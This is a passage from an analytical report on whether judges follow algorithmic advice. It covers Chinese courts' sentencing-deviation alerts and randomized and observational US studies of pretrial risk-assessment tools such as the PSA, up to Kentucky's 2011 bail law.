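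### Must every judge explain a rejection?

In 2022, The Decoder reported that judges in China must consult an AI system before passing sentence and explain in writing if they reject its advice. This much-repeated report gave the impression that the requirement already applied nationwide. It was based on Chen's article in the South China Morning Post, so the two count as one source. Chen relied on a report by Xu Jianfeng, who heads an information centre. As Chen relays it, Xu's report describes what the software does, but a duty on every judge would need a rule.

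China's 2020 rules require judges to search for past judgments only in certain cases. Judges must explain how they used those judgments, whether they found them with AI or by hand. Yibin's platform prompts leaders to give reasons. Shanghai's specification lets judges ignore a warning, and the Supreme People's Court's December 2022 opinions on AI let users decline AI's help.

Still, the press claim has some basis in Luo's finding about justifying deviations to court leaders, and a local court can impose such a duty without a national rule. The best reading is that some Chinese judges have to explain some deviations, depending on the court and the kind of case. The claim is unsupported if it means that every judge must do so in every case.

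### Language models and the next generation of alerts

Shenzhen's language-model system had worked on 700,000 cases by August 2026, or about 27,000 a month since it began. That total doesn't measure how many rulings the system influenced.

Researchers have also begun to use language models to detect deviations. In *A Sentencing Normativity Prediction Method Based on Multi-Source Knowledge Aggregation*, Jing and Wang (2026) use one to turn each criminal case into a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. They use these graphs to find similar cases. Their model combines those cases with the text of the criminal law and classifies the sentence as too light, reasonable or too heavy. Its F1 score, which is higher when a system finds more of the unreasonable sentences and raises fewer false alarms, beat those of the rival models they tested. The model performed worse when the researchers removed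 either the law or the similar cases.

Unlike a simple average, this comparison takes the law into account. But a model like this learns from sentences already given one of the three labels, so its own "too heavy" labels can be no better than the ones it learned from.

Drafting software may also make deviations harder to find. Shenzhen's model writes reasons for a decision the judge has already made, so a detector like the LSTM would be analyzing text written to fit the sentence. If a judge chose 36 months where 20 would be usual, the drafting model would stress whatever in the file supports 36. The detector would then predict a longer sentence, and the gap between the predicted and actual sentences could shrink below the threshold for an alert.

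## How Chinese judges respond to the alerts

Chinese courts have published a good deal about what their alert software can do, but no court appears to have published how many alerts it issued or how many of them judges accepted or rejected. Outsiders know about judges' behaviour mostly from interviews, some fieldwork and the arguments of legal scholars. One study of Shanghai's prosecutors gives figures, but they are easy to misread.

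### Justifying a deviation

Luo comes closest to describing what happens after an alert, finding that judges must justify a deviation to court leaders. Luo adds that some platforms automatically propose a "correction". Accepting it is quicker than writing a defence of the original ruling.

Luo also reports that judges at a court in Jiangsu described their platform as offering "multiple-choice justice". They were describing software that drafts whole judgments from templates and leaves judges little room to add their own views, so the phrase isn't direct evidence about alerts. But a judge who chooses from the software's options will rarely produce a draft that the same software flags. In such a court, alerts could fall almost to zero while judges made fewer and fewer of the decisions themselves.

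Luo doesn't report how many judges or courts these findings are based on, or how often leaders let a judge keep a deviation she had justified. The approval rate would be the most useful of these figures because it would show whether the rule mainly inconveniences judges or lets leaders block most deviations.

Fan argues from official documents that constant visibility pushes judges towards formal uniformity, and gives examples of how finely courts divide up a judge's work. A Shanghai system compares a case with a set standard at 23 points and can issue a warning at each. The intermediate court in Taizhou, Zhejiang province, tracks 60 risk indicators and marks warnings in red, yellow or blue. Fan also quotes a book on online case handling that describes guides to common types of case as the yardstick for deciding whether a judge has ruled wrongly. Under that standard, a judge who departs from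 a guide could be found to have made a wrong ruling.

Supporters of the technology agree with Fan that it monitors judges. Jia Yu (2024), then president of Shanghai's high court, writes in *论数字法院*, an article on digital courts, that the software gives courts uninterrupted quality checks and risk warnings. Jia also insists that the judge must remain in charge. Fan doubts that a judge can do so while others watch every step, but neither of them measured the software's effect on rulings. Fan infers the effect on judges from the rules they work under, and the strength of that inference depends on the penalties behind those rules.

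### What a judge risks

*Pressures on Chinese Judges under Xi* (Xin He, 2021) draws on interviews with 17 judges and three former judges from different regions and levels of court. The interviews were about the judicial reforms that began in 2014, not software, but they help show what judges fear.

Judges are responsible for their cases for life, including for factual mistakes and paperwork errors that cause "serious consequences", a phrase with no precise definition. Courts find mistakes through appeals, internal checks and complaints from the public, and every complaint must get an official reply. People have complained about typing errors and about judges who interrupted them. Judges also answer for the mistakes of their assistants and clerks, some of whom have no law degree. Xin He compares old cases to time bombs that a petition or an inspection could set off years later.

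In a companion article on court management, Fan sorts these liabilities into three levels. The most serious applies only if a judge broke the law on purpose, or if her gross negligence caused a wrong ruling with serious consequences. The second covers lesser errors that leave the result correct. The third is performance appraisal, which can lead to a judge losing her position. An unusual sentence would hardly meet the test for the first level, but it could more easily hurt her appraisal. Departing from similar cases can also require her to take the case to court leaders, a meeting of judges or the adjudication committee.

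Judges worry about their records as well as their rulings. In one case Xin He describes, a senior official at a coastal court approached a judge about a lawsuit in which his son's law firm was acting. She ignored the request, and he retaliated by arranging a complaint against her. When this came out, he lost his position, but the judge also received public criticism for not recording his approach. A judge who remembers such a case would think carefully before leaving an unanswered alert in a file, even if she were sure of her sentence.

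Xin He separates influence that the Party condemns, such as favours for friends and relatives, from influence it approves of, such as supervision by court leaders. Judges had become more willing to resist the first kind. One ruled against a defendant whom a local Party official favoured, after the court had stalled for months and tried to settle the case. Influence of the approved kind had persisted and in some respects grown stronger. The vice-president of one intermediate court, worried that higher courts were overturning more of its rulings, asked for a briefing on every case in which the judges disagreed. She had no power to sign the judgments, yet judges had followed all her suggestions so far. An alert that brings in a court leader is also influence of the approved kind, so judges' resistance to favours is a poor guide to how they would respond to it.

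Judges are also short of time. A reform completed in 2017 cut their number from 210,000 to 120,000, and judges in the lowest courts commonly handled more than 300 cases a year. A judge who works 250 eight-hour days and handles 300 cases has less than seven hours for each, before subtracting time for the meetings and poverty-relief work that judges also have to do. Spending two hours justifying a deviation would use nearly a third of that time. Caseloads have since grown. Chinese courts accepted 45.57 million cases in 2023, 15.6 per cent more than the year before, according to the Supreme People's Court's 2024 work report. If there were still 120,000 judges, that would be about 380 new cases each.

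Zhang Nan, Cao Peiling and colleagues (2024) interviewed 51 judges for *法官工作时间贫困感的前因及其司法决策后果的质性探究*, a study of how a constant shortage of time affects judges' decisions. They trace the shortage to heavy workloads, appraisal targets and thin staffing. A judge in a hurry will probably do whatever is quickest. If she can dismiss an alert with a click, she may well do so without reading it. If keeping her sentence means writing to a court leader, changing the sentence is quicker. Time pressure could therefore make judges ignore alerts in Shanghai, where the specification allows it, and obey them in the courts that Luo describes.

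Appraisal targets can also favour ordinary rulings where there are no alerts. Managers at a local court that Fan visited wanted to limit how many further proceedings each dispute produced, so they set every judge targets for how many parties accepted a ruling without appealing, how many sought a retrial and how many complied voluntarily. Judges who missed the targets lost points and their chance of an award. An unexpected ruling is more likely to bring an appeal, so a cautious judge has a reason to stay near the usual outcome.

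### Suggested sentences in Shanghai

The only figures on how Chinese judges treat computer-generated sentences come from Wanqiang Wu and Xifen Lin, whose fieldwork also found the anchoring effect among Shanghai prosecutors. They used data from the city's prosecutors, who can get a suggested sentence from the 206 system before recommending one to the court. Judges accepted 75.8 per cent of the recommendations prosecutors made with the system's help and 65.6 per cent of the others. Cases with AI assistance took 23 per cent less time.

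The judges were accepting or rejecting a prosecutor's recommendation, so a higher agreement rate may not reflect deference. The software learned from past verdicts, so it may have raised the rate by helping prosecutors predict what judges would have decided anyway.

The cases may also have differed. Wu and Lin's summary doesn't explain why prosecutors used the software in some cases and not in others. Suppose judges accept 90 per cent of recommendations in simple cases and 50 per cent in hard ones, with or without the software. If 65 per cent of the AI-assisted cases and 40 per cent of the others are simple, judges will accept 76 per cent of recommendations in the first group and 66 per cent in the second. These invented figures produce almost exactly the gap in Shanghai, even though they assume the software has no effect.

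The law also raises acceptance rates. When a defendant admits guilt and accepts punishment, the court should generally adopt the prosecutors' recommendation, as Lin and Li explain in *Bindingness or Determinacy*, a study of drunk-driving cases. Defendants enter such pleas in 87 per cent of criminal cases in China, according to Wu and Lin. A judge who accepts a recommendation in such a case may be following the criminal procedure law rather than the software.

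The software may have more influence before the case reaches the judge. Wu and Lin describe how a prosecutor might tell a suspect that the system predicts three to five years and offer to recommend the lower end in return for a guilty plea. If the suspect agrees, the judge receives a sentence that both sides have accepted, and she may not know that it began as a prediction. Defence lawyers can't use the system and often don't know that prosecutors have, so if it matched the suspect with the wrong cases, probably nobody in the courtroom will point that out.

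Wu and Lin also worry that officials could blame the algorithm or its developer for mistakes. Xin He's interviews make this worry less convincing when applied to judges. If a judge has to answer for her clerk's errors, her court probably would not excuse her for trusting a program. Prosecutors may find it easier to shift the blame, since they don't decide the sentence.

### Reasons to doubt that judges obey

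Similar-case software often works badly, and some of its critics work in the courts. Xiao Kai, Ji Xiaotong and Niu Yuanhong (2024), who work at a district court in Shanghai, discuss platforms that automatically show judges similar cases in *从经验理性到数字理性*. They report problems with the data, the information processing, the algorithms and the way judges cite the results, and they want courts to improve the deviation alerts. Shuai Yinan (2020), in *人工智能辅助司法裁判的现实可能与必要限度*, argues that such systems have trouble recognising complex, novel or highly publicised cases. Judges are more likely to have a good reason to deviate in these cases, and after a few bad matches they could start ignoring the alerts.

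By the end of 2021, according to a yearbook that Fan cites, 3,256 Chinese courts had systems that could show judges similar cases automatically, and 3,191 had systems that could help write a search report. These official figures count courts that have each feature, so they can't show whether judges read the cases.

Judges may also comply only on paper. Wang Yijue discusses other scholars' complaint that some judges still choose a sentence by overall impression and then fill in the steps of the sentencing guideline to match. Wang doesn't think this discredits the guidelines, as long as the final sentence is lawful and passes the check. But a judge can also write a justification to fit a sentence she has already chosen, so a written reason in the file doesn't prove that she reconsidered anything. No study appears to have documented judges closing alerts with stock reasons, though some probably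 do.

Wang also points out that an alert compares only the final sentence with the prediction, so it can't show what caused a gap between them. The judge may have given too much weight to an old conviction, or the software may have missed it. Without knowing which, she can either reread the whole file or change the sentence.

Xin He found judges manipulating another measure, the share of cases their court had closed. Shortly before the court had to submit its annual statistics, many told people to withdraw their lawsuits and promised to take the cases back afterwards. This raised the share without settling any disputes. It is good evidence that Chinese judges respond to measurement, and suggests that some would learn to satisfy an alert without changing how they decide cases.

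Fan's second article gives another reason for doubt, though it is hard to reconcile with the first. Between October 2023 and July 2024, Fan interviewed court presidents, division heads and heads of case-management departments. One said that judges who did well and judges who did badly differed in pay by about 1,000 yuan a year, which was "about equal to no incentive". Awards often rotated among judges, and promotion depended on too many other things. Several managers admitted that they often couldn't explain what their data meant for a judge's work. Managers who want stronger powers have some reason to describe their present ones as weak, but a court that can't interpret its own figures will struggle to use them to discipline anyone.

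The Supreme People's Court has also relaxed some of the pressure. *Bridging or Widening the Gap* (Bao, 2026), a document-based master's thesis, reports that in 2024 the court cut the number of indicators and ended rankings between courts because officials had begun to focus on improving their numbers. It is uncertain whether this changed much for judges, since the court had abolished "unscientific" indicators before, and Xin He found local leaders still comparing the old rates informally. Bao also found that the formulas in a patent for case-evaluation software leave out legal reasoning and procedural fairness, so explaining an unusual ruling well would not improve a judge's evaluation under that system.

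Judges probably don't all obey the alerts, since bad matches give them a reason to ignore some and weak managers make it possible, but this evidence doesn't show how often they do. The pay gap is a poor measure of what judges fear, because 1,000 yuan matters far less than an investigation that could end a career. A judge might reasonably ignore routine alerts but comply in any case that could cause her trouble later.

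### Measuring rulings before and after

No study appears to have compared rulings before and after a Chinese court introduced deviation alerts. Papagianneas's dissertation, *Smart courts, smart justice*, covers court automation from 2013 to 2022 and attributes its rapid spread to the Party's ideas about law and science, but it does not examine how judges use the platforms. The study that trained neural networks on 460,486 judgments looks for unusual sentences that courts have already imposed, and does not test how judges react to an alert.

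Comparing rulings before and after the alerts were introduced would be misleading, because Chinese rulings were probably becoming more uniform anyway. Gu Peidong (2018) describes in *判例自发性运用现象的生成与效应* how the publication of judgments online led judges, lawyers and litigants to use past cases of their own accord, partly out of self-interest, since a similar ruling is a useful argument. Courts have also issued new sentencing guidelines, and since 2023 court leaders have resumed checking draft judgments. In Wu Yuhao's Beijing data, most judges were already close to the average without alerts, so there may be little deviation left for an alert to remove.

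A thesis from Taiwan, which has its own courts and laws, offers a partial model for studying the alerts. *The Effect of the Number of Crimes and the Sum of Declared Sentences* (Chao, 2026) uses judgments from 2013 to 2023 to test whether the total terms set for people convicted of several crimes changed when courts received new sentencing guidance in 2018 and a sentencing information system in 2023. One of its methods, regression discontinuity, can compare rulings just before and just after a change, when little else should have changed. But the Taiwanese system gives judges information, which isn't the same as reporting a deviation to their superiors.

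Because Chinese provinces introduced their platforms at different times, a study could estimate the effect of the alerts by comparing courts that had them with similar courts that did not. Suppose that the share of sentences outside the usual range falls from 12 to 7 per cent in a court that introduces alerts, and from 11 to 9 per cent over the same period in a similar court without them. Changes that affected both courts probably account for 2 points of the first court's 5-point fall. The estimated effect of the alerts is the remaining 3 points, provided that the two courts would otherwise have followed the same trend.

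Researchers would need judges' drafts, with the times of each change, because a judge who expects an alert may lower her sentence before the software checks it, and the final judgment alone would not show this. They would also need to know the court's threshold for alerts. If many sentences fell just inside the threshold, that would suggest judges were avoiding alerts. Finally, researchers would need the facts from the police or prosecution file to tell whether the sentence had changed or the judge had described the crime differently to fit the sentence.

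An experiment would be better still. For some months, a court could keep checking every draft with its software but show the alerts in only a random half of the flagged cases and silently record the rest. Suppose each half contains 200 flagged drafts, and judges change the sentence in 60 of the drafts with visible alerts and in 20 of those with hidden alerts, perhaps because a colleague raised a doubt. The visible alerts would then account for about 40 changes, or one in every five drafts where they appeared. Legal experts who didn't know which drafts had visible alerts could then judge whether the new sentences were better. The court could also send some alerts to the judge alone and others to a leader as well, to measure the second reader's effect.

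Outsiders are unlikely to get such data soon. Fan notes that since 2023 the courts have sharply restricted the publication of judgments and access to judicial data, so the public record that earlier researchers used has shrunk. The courts may need to do very little to produce the data themselves. Shanghai's specification already calls for an on-screen count of the alerts a judge has left unanswered, and for a menu of explanations when she marks the software's advice as wrong. If suppliers built what the specification describes, Shanghai could publish monthly totals of unanswered alerts and of the explanations judges chose.

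## Whether US judges follow risk recommendations

American researchers have done much of the research that is still missing in China. They have counted how often rulings match recommendations in hundreds of thousands of cases and interviewed judges about the tools. In several counties, they have run trials in which judges saw the recommendations in some cases but not in others. The counts are the easiest of these findings to misread.

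### Agreement by chance

Suppose judges release 70 per cent of defendants when they have no advice, a tool recommends release for 80 per cent, and the two sets of choices are statistically independent. The judge's decision and the tool's recommendation will both be release in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent of cases, and both will be detention in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 per cent. They will therefore agree in 62 per cent of cases, even though the judges have not seen any recommendations.

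If *j* is the share of defendants whom judges release, and *t* is the share for whom the tool recommends release, then

chance agreement = *j* × *t* + (1 − *j*) × (1 − *t*)

Chance agreement depends on how often judges release defendants and how often the tool recommends it. This tool recommends release in 80 per cent of cases, so a judge who released everyone would agree with it that often. If judges became harsher and released only 30 per cent of defendants, chance agreement would fall to 38 per cent, which could be mistaken for defiance even if the judges had never seen the tool.

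Judges and risk tools usually agree more often than chance predicts, since both rely on the defendant's criminal record. Because they can agree without the judge deferring to the tool, the best evidence comes from courts where researchers randomly chose which cases got the tool's advice.

### Trials that withheld the advice

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner does the judge's work at hearings held soon after arrest. The commissioner can accept a signature bond, a promise to return to court, or demand cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers at Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab tested the PSA at these hearings.

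*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how cases were assigned. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff gave the commissioner a printout with the scores, a recommendation and the criminal history behind them only if the number was even. Only the clerk knew which number came next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. The first year's data, counting only each person's first case, cover 1,891 cases, 948 with the printout and 943 without.

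*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that rulings by Dane County's commissioners matched the tool's recommendations in 75.5 per cent of cases with the printout and 69.9 per cent without it. Chance alone would have produced about 57 per cent. Commissioners without the printout had not seen the advice, so their agreement does not show that they followed it. The effect of the advice is the difference between the groups, 5.6 percentage points, or about one ruling in 18. The standard error is 2.0 points, so the true effect probably lies between 2 and 10 points.

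Imai and colleagues had concluded from almost the same data that the printout had little overall impact. The two findings are compatible because the printout moved rulings towards the tool's recommendation, whether that was cash or a signature bond. Where the tool recommended a signature bond, commissioners demanded cash in 15 per cent of cases without the printout and 11 per cent with it. Where it recommended cash, they demanded cash in 43 per cent of cases without the printout and 52 per cent with it. These changes cancelled out, so the overall share of defendants facing cash bail stayed at about 25 per cent.

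The effect may also have differed between men and women. With the printout, the share of women who received a signature bond rose from 79 to 84 per cent, while the share of men fell from 74 to 72. Imai and colleagues call their evidence on this "potentially suggestive", which seems right because only about a fifth of the defendants were women and chance could produce gaps of this size. Since the PSA does not use a defendant's sex, any real difference would come from how commissioners used the advice.

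Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether the advice reduced mistakes. They counted it as a mistake to give a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a new offence, or to demand cash from someone who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly. But the trial split cases at random, so both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If commissioners give signature bonds to more of these people in one group than in the other, they must be demanding cash from fewer of them.

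In the first year's data, 22.4 per cent of defendants whose cases were decided without the printout received a signature bond and then committed a new offence, and 52.4 per cent received one and did not. With the printout, the figures were 21.3 and 53.1 per cent. So wrongly lenient rulings fell by 1.1 percentage points and wrongly harsh ones by 0.7. Chance could easily produce a combined drop of 1.8 points in a trial this small, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in commissioners' error rates.

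The final results, from the full 30 months, are similar. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report modest but statistically significant shifts towards the recommendations. Some shifts were fairly large. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new criminal activity, 45 per cent received a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout, against 58 per cent without it. But the advice did not change how many people missed court or offended again, how many days they spent in jail before trial, or the measures of racial fairness.

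The researchers offer two tentative reasons. The PSA did not distinguish risk levels well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. Bail also seemed to matter little, since only about 5 per cent of people would behave well under one kind of bond and badly under another. If both are right, outcomes would have barely changed even if commissioners had followed the PSA much more often.

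A newer and larger trial comes from Utah, where judges first decide on release from papers, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases from four counties. Researchers randomly decided whether the judge in each case would see the PSA and its recommendation. The table compares the two trials, using percentages calculated from the published counts. "Released" means that the judge did not demand cash, although some of these people stayed in jail for other reasons.

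| | Dane County, advice hidden | Dane County, advice shown | Utah, advice hidden | Utah, advice shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released, all cases | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
| Released, where the tool recommended it | 85% | 89% | 20% | 28% |
| Not released, where the tool recommended against it | 43% | 52% | 85% | 84% |
| Agreement rate | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |

Risk recommendations raised agreement by about 6 points in both Dane County and Utah. Dane County's commissioners agreed with the recommendations more often than Utah's judges did, but that gap existed before anyone saw a recommendation, because Utah's judges were much harsher than the tool. The advice made Utah's judges more lenient, while it made Dane County's commissioners more lenient with some people and stricter with others.

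Both trials could be understating the tool's influence. The same officials decided cases with and without the advice, so they may have learned from the printouts that the tool rates, say, older defendants with short records as low risk, and applied that lesson when they had no printout. Agreement would then rise in both groups and the measured effect would shrink. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that this did not happen, and used only first arrests to make the assumption safer. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges whose responsiveness depends on how researchers set up the trial, in order to find out how far this would distort the estimated effect. A simulation cannot show how much the real commissioners learned, but the 5.6 points are probably better read as the effect of seeing a particular printout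 than as the effect of having the tool available.

### Which recommendations judges reject

An average effect of 6 points could mean that all judges defer a little, or that they defer in some kinds of cases and not in others. Evidence from Virginia's sentencing tool can help distinguish the two. The tool gives judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies and recommends diverting those with low scores from prison to an alternative such as probation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines what happened after the state introduced it.

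Judges gave longer sentences than before to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower scores. But they often imprisoned people whom the tool recommended diverting. Stevenson and Doleac detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. The judges' deviations also followed a pattern, which suggested that they were pursuing goals that were not built into the tool.

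Age was the clearest example of judges departing from risk scores. Young people reoffend more, so a tool that predicts reoffending will usually score them as riskier. Pennsylvania's sentencing tool gives 5 points out of a possible 18 to anyone under 21 and none to people over 49. Virginia's judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants despite their scores, which fits an old idea that the young are less to blame. A judge who holds this view may agree that a 20-year-old thief is more likely to steal again than a 50-year-old one, and still think the younger thief deserves the shorter sentence.

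Judges in Virginia were lenient towards young defendants and sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score. Flagging every deviation from the recommendations would have discouraged both practices. Pruss notes in summarising this research that strict adherence would have lengthened young people's sentences.

Virginia judges appeared to use the risk scores less over time, according to Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 working paper. Kentucky judges took up their pretrial tool quickly, then dropped it as officials' support weakened. A trial or survey in a tool's first year may therefore overstate its lasting effect. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* describes Virginia judges' use of their state's tool as highly variable and reports a survey in which their attitudes toward it were quite divided.

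*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) has the largest recent count, covering 251,917 arraignments, the first court hearings after arrest, from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool predicts whether a person will return to court and recommends one of three options: release without conditions, consider all options, or do not release without conditions. It recommended release for 79 per cent of people facing a violent felony charge and 77 per cent of those facing a nonviolent one. Judges followed those recommendations in 30 per cent of the violent felony cases and 51 per cent of the nonviolent ones, compared with 83 per cent for misdemeanours, which are less serious.

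These three rates differ mostly because judges release people at different rates for each type of charge. They released 25 per cent of everyone facing a violent felony charge, 42 per cent of those facing a nonviolent one and 78 per cent of those facing a misdemeanour. If their decisions had been unrelated to the tool's output, they would have followed its release recommendations at those same rates. The actual figures are only 5 to 9 percentage points higher, and the extra agreement may come from judges reading the same criminal records that the tool uses. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether judges considered the recommendations.

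Judges in the Bronx matched release recommendations in 72 per cent of nonviolent felony cases, compared with 39 to 43 per cent in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. But for most charges, Bronx judges were also the most likely to release people the tool recommended against releasing, which looks more like general leniency than respect for the tool. In Queens, agreement with release recommendations in violent felony cases fell from 38 to 27 per cent in two years. The study can't separate the influence of judges' views from that of each borough's prosecutors, who also see the assessment and argue for or against bail.

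The racial pattern is harder to attribute to chance. The tool recommended release for 87 per cent of Black people, 88 per cent of Hispanic people and 85 per cent of white people. In violent felony cases where it recommended release, judges released 26 per cent of Black people, 32 per cent of Hispanic people and 43 per cent of white people. When Goh and colleagues controlled for other differences, such as criminal history, the gap between Black and white people shrank from 17 percentage points to 9.

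They attribute much of the gap to double counting. A past failure to come to court already lowers a person's score. If the tool still recommends release and the judge refuses because of that failure, she counts it twice. Judges also double-counted old convictions and unstable housing, which are more common among people disadvantaged by policing and the economy. The argument is strongest if the only question is whether the person will return to court, which is the purpose of bail under New York law. Judges there can't set bail to protect the public. But the same law requires them to consider factors such as past use of firearms and whether the alleged crime caused serious harm. Not all of these factors help to predict a missed court date, so a judge who considers them all may deviate from the recommendation without having misread the risk.

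*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a 2024 RAND study by Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, also found that judges who rejected recommendations for release often gave more weight to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge than the tool did. About 15 per cent of the judges followed release recommendations less than 40 per cent of the time, while 22 per cent followed them more than 70 per cent of the time. A judge's age, previous job and area helped to predict which group the judge would be in, but nothing the researchers measured explained half the variation.

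In New York, a tool that flagged every case in which a judge rejected a recommendation to release the defendant would issue a warning in about 55 per cent of all violent felony cases. A judge warned that often would soon stop reading the warnings, and a court president who received them all would learn mainly that judges in general disagree with the tool.

### Why judges leave the advice unused

Pennsylvania's tool is the clearest case of judges ignoring a risk tool. Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. Judges called the tool "useless" and "a non-thing", and even strong supporters of risk assessment disliked this version. In its first analysis, the commission found that the tool had no effect on sentencing.

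The tool's history explains much of this. The legislature ordered a risk tool in 2010, and the commission received more than 100 public comments on its proposals, most of them hostile. Critics feared that the tool would deepen racial bias, while probation officers objected to the extra work. The commission removed the most disputed features one at a time. An early version showed judges the person's score and how it compared with other people's scores. The version that courts began using in July 2020 shows a small box that reads "NA" if the person's risk is moderate and "Additional Information" if it is low or high, so a judge can't tell from the box which of the two it is.

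This prompt to order a background report doesn't help judges who already order one for nearly everyone, and it is unlikely to persuade judges in counties that seldom use such reports. Pruss wrote to or called 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk probably knew more about the tool than most. Neglect of the tool may be more widespread than her interviews suggest.

Her study offers less evidence about tools that give a clear recommendation. For *The Intuitive-Override Model*, DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges in three places that use one such tool, the PSA. The judges described a tension between a statistical score and their efforts to learn about a defendant's life. They also said that they looked at criminal background and earlier violence to decide how blameworthy someone was. The PSA already uses those facts to predict behaviour, so this may be how the double counting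 in New York arises.

Other judges use the scores only when it suits them. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), Esthappan interviewed 27 judges, 44 per cent of those who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts. He also interviewed prosecutors, public defenders and pretrial officers, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one court. A hearing most often lasts about five minutes, in which the judge has to keep a crowded docket moving, protect the public while imposing the lightest conditions that will work, and make a decision she could defend if it reached the news.

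Esthappan found that judges cited risk scores selectively, to justify harsher conditions. Suppose a judge sets the same large bail for two men. The first has a high score, which she cites. The second has a low score but faces a disturbing charge, and she cites the charge instead. Court records would show that she followed one recommendation and rejected the other, but she may have made both decisions before looking at the scores and used the first man's score as a public justification.

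This fits Albright's argument about blame, since a high score gives a judge something to blame if people call her harsh. But the habit Esthappan describes can't be universal, because in the Utah trial the advice made judges more lenient. Utah's judges decided alone at a screen, with no one to persuade. That might explain the result, but no one has tested this.

Judges' own estimates of how often they comply are a poor guide to whether they follow the tool. Esthappan cites a national survey in which 79 per cent of judges said their decisions were always or often consistent with the tool's recommendations. That may be true in some of their courts, but agreement doesn't show that the tool influenced the decisions. A judge who releases most people will believe she follows a lenient tool, even if she would have made the same decisions without it.

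### Recommendations that change before the judge sees them

All these comparisons assume that the recommendation on the judge's desk came from the tool. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, found that this often isn't so. She interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, most of them pretrial officers and their supervisors, and visited eight jurisdictions. She concentrated on Virginia, where every pretrial agency uses the same tool. (It's a different tool from the one that Stevenson and Doleac studied, which judges use at sentencing.)

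In Virginia, an officer interviews the arrested person in jail, looks up their criminal record, and assigns points for each risk factor. The total determines the person's risk level. A chart combines this level with the type of charge to produce a recommendation to release or detain. The officer may override the recommendation if she thinks special circumstances justify it, but she has to explain why in writing. The judge can then see that the final recommendation came from the officer and not the tool.

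Officers also change the result without leaving any trace, by adjusting the inputs, so the judge sees an ordinary printout. Employment is one of the factors, and the manual counts a person as employed if he works at least 20 hours a week. One officer told Riley that he didn't care whether a defendant declared the income, because he thought the question was about whether the person had a structured use of his time. Another officer might want to see payslips. Suppose a man does 25 hours of cash-in-hand roofing each week and sits one point below the next risk level. The first officer would count him as employed, and the tool would recommend release. An officer who required payslips would not, so the man would gain a point, move up a level, and might face a recommendation of detention.

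Some people get no score because they never do the interview it requires. Jail staff sometimes describe the interview so badly that people refuse it, and pretrial officers suspected that some staff made up refusals to avoid arranging interviews. A public defender told Riley that the court then holds the missing score against the client. The PSA avoids this problem because it needs no interview, but someone must decide which old convictions count as "violent", and local criminal codes don't settle it. One county manager complained that her state had told each jurisdiction to fill in the software however made most sense to them.

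Riley's interviews do not show how often officers adjust the inputs, or in which direction, but they make every agreement rate in this field harder to interpret. If an officer who knows the local judge nudges the score towards what that judge will accept, agreement will rise and the judge will appear to be deferring to the tool, even though the officer is deferring to the judge. If officers nudge the score in favour of defendants they find sympathetic and the judge restores the original result, the records will show a deviation even though the judge agreed with the tool's unadjusted result. The random trials avoid part of this problem, since similar adjustments should occur in both groups, but they still measure the effect of the tool as staff operate it. In Chinese courts that use software to extract the facts, this discretion has moved from officers to programmers and to the judges who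 correct the software.

### How far the evidence reaches

The two trials support Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion that risk tools have had modest effects at most. An extra 6 rulings in 100 is a real effect, and it can determine whether a person who scores 5 in Dane County has to post cash bail. But it is far from the widespread obedience that some critics of these tools expected.

The conclusion is narrower than it may seem. The review mainly covers English-language research from 2010 to 2025. The reviewers found studies through targeted searches, citations and their own knowledge of the field, and they warn that this may have skewed the selection. The evidence is nearly all American and covers few tools, and both trials tested the same one, the PSA. A language model that read the whole case file and wrote out its reasons might persuade judges more or irritate them more, but the trials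 don't show which.

Anwar and colleagues also note that the vast majority of places with these tools generally can't require judges to follow them. Unlike the judges in Luo's study, a Dane County commissioner who disregarded the printout did not have to defend the choice to a superior. The incentives view would predict small effects in such courts, and these effects leave open what happens when deviating has consequences for the judge. The main American test comes from Kentucky, where legislators told judges to give a reason for deviating.

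## What Kentucky's bail law shows about the cost of deviating

In June 2011, a new Kentucky law recommended release without money bail for people at two of the three risk levels. The courts already had risk levels, and the risk tool stayed the same, so the state is a good place to test Albright's view that a recommendation influences judges by changing how much blame they face.

### Bail by telephone

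Kentucky judges usually set bail over the phone. Within 24 hours of a person's arrival in jail, a pretrial officer interviews them, calculates a risk score and calls a judge. The officer describes the charges and the incident, and the judge decides in a few minutes without seeing the defendant. Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so people who can't pay can't use a bondsman. *Who decides* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges whose judge set bail at $7,500. He couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

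From March 2011 to June 2013, officers scored defendants with 12 yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points. A score of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high, and the officer told the judge only the level. Suppose a man with a settled address has another case pending (7 points), has missed court before (2), has misdemeanour convictions (2) and has a history of drug abuse (2). He scores 13, which is moderate risk. If he also can't prove he has enough money to live on, he scores 14 and the officer tells the judge he is high risk.

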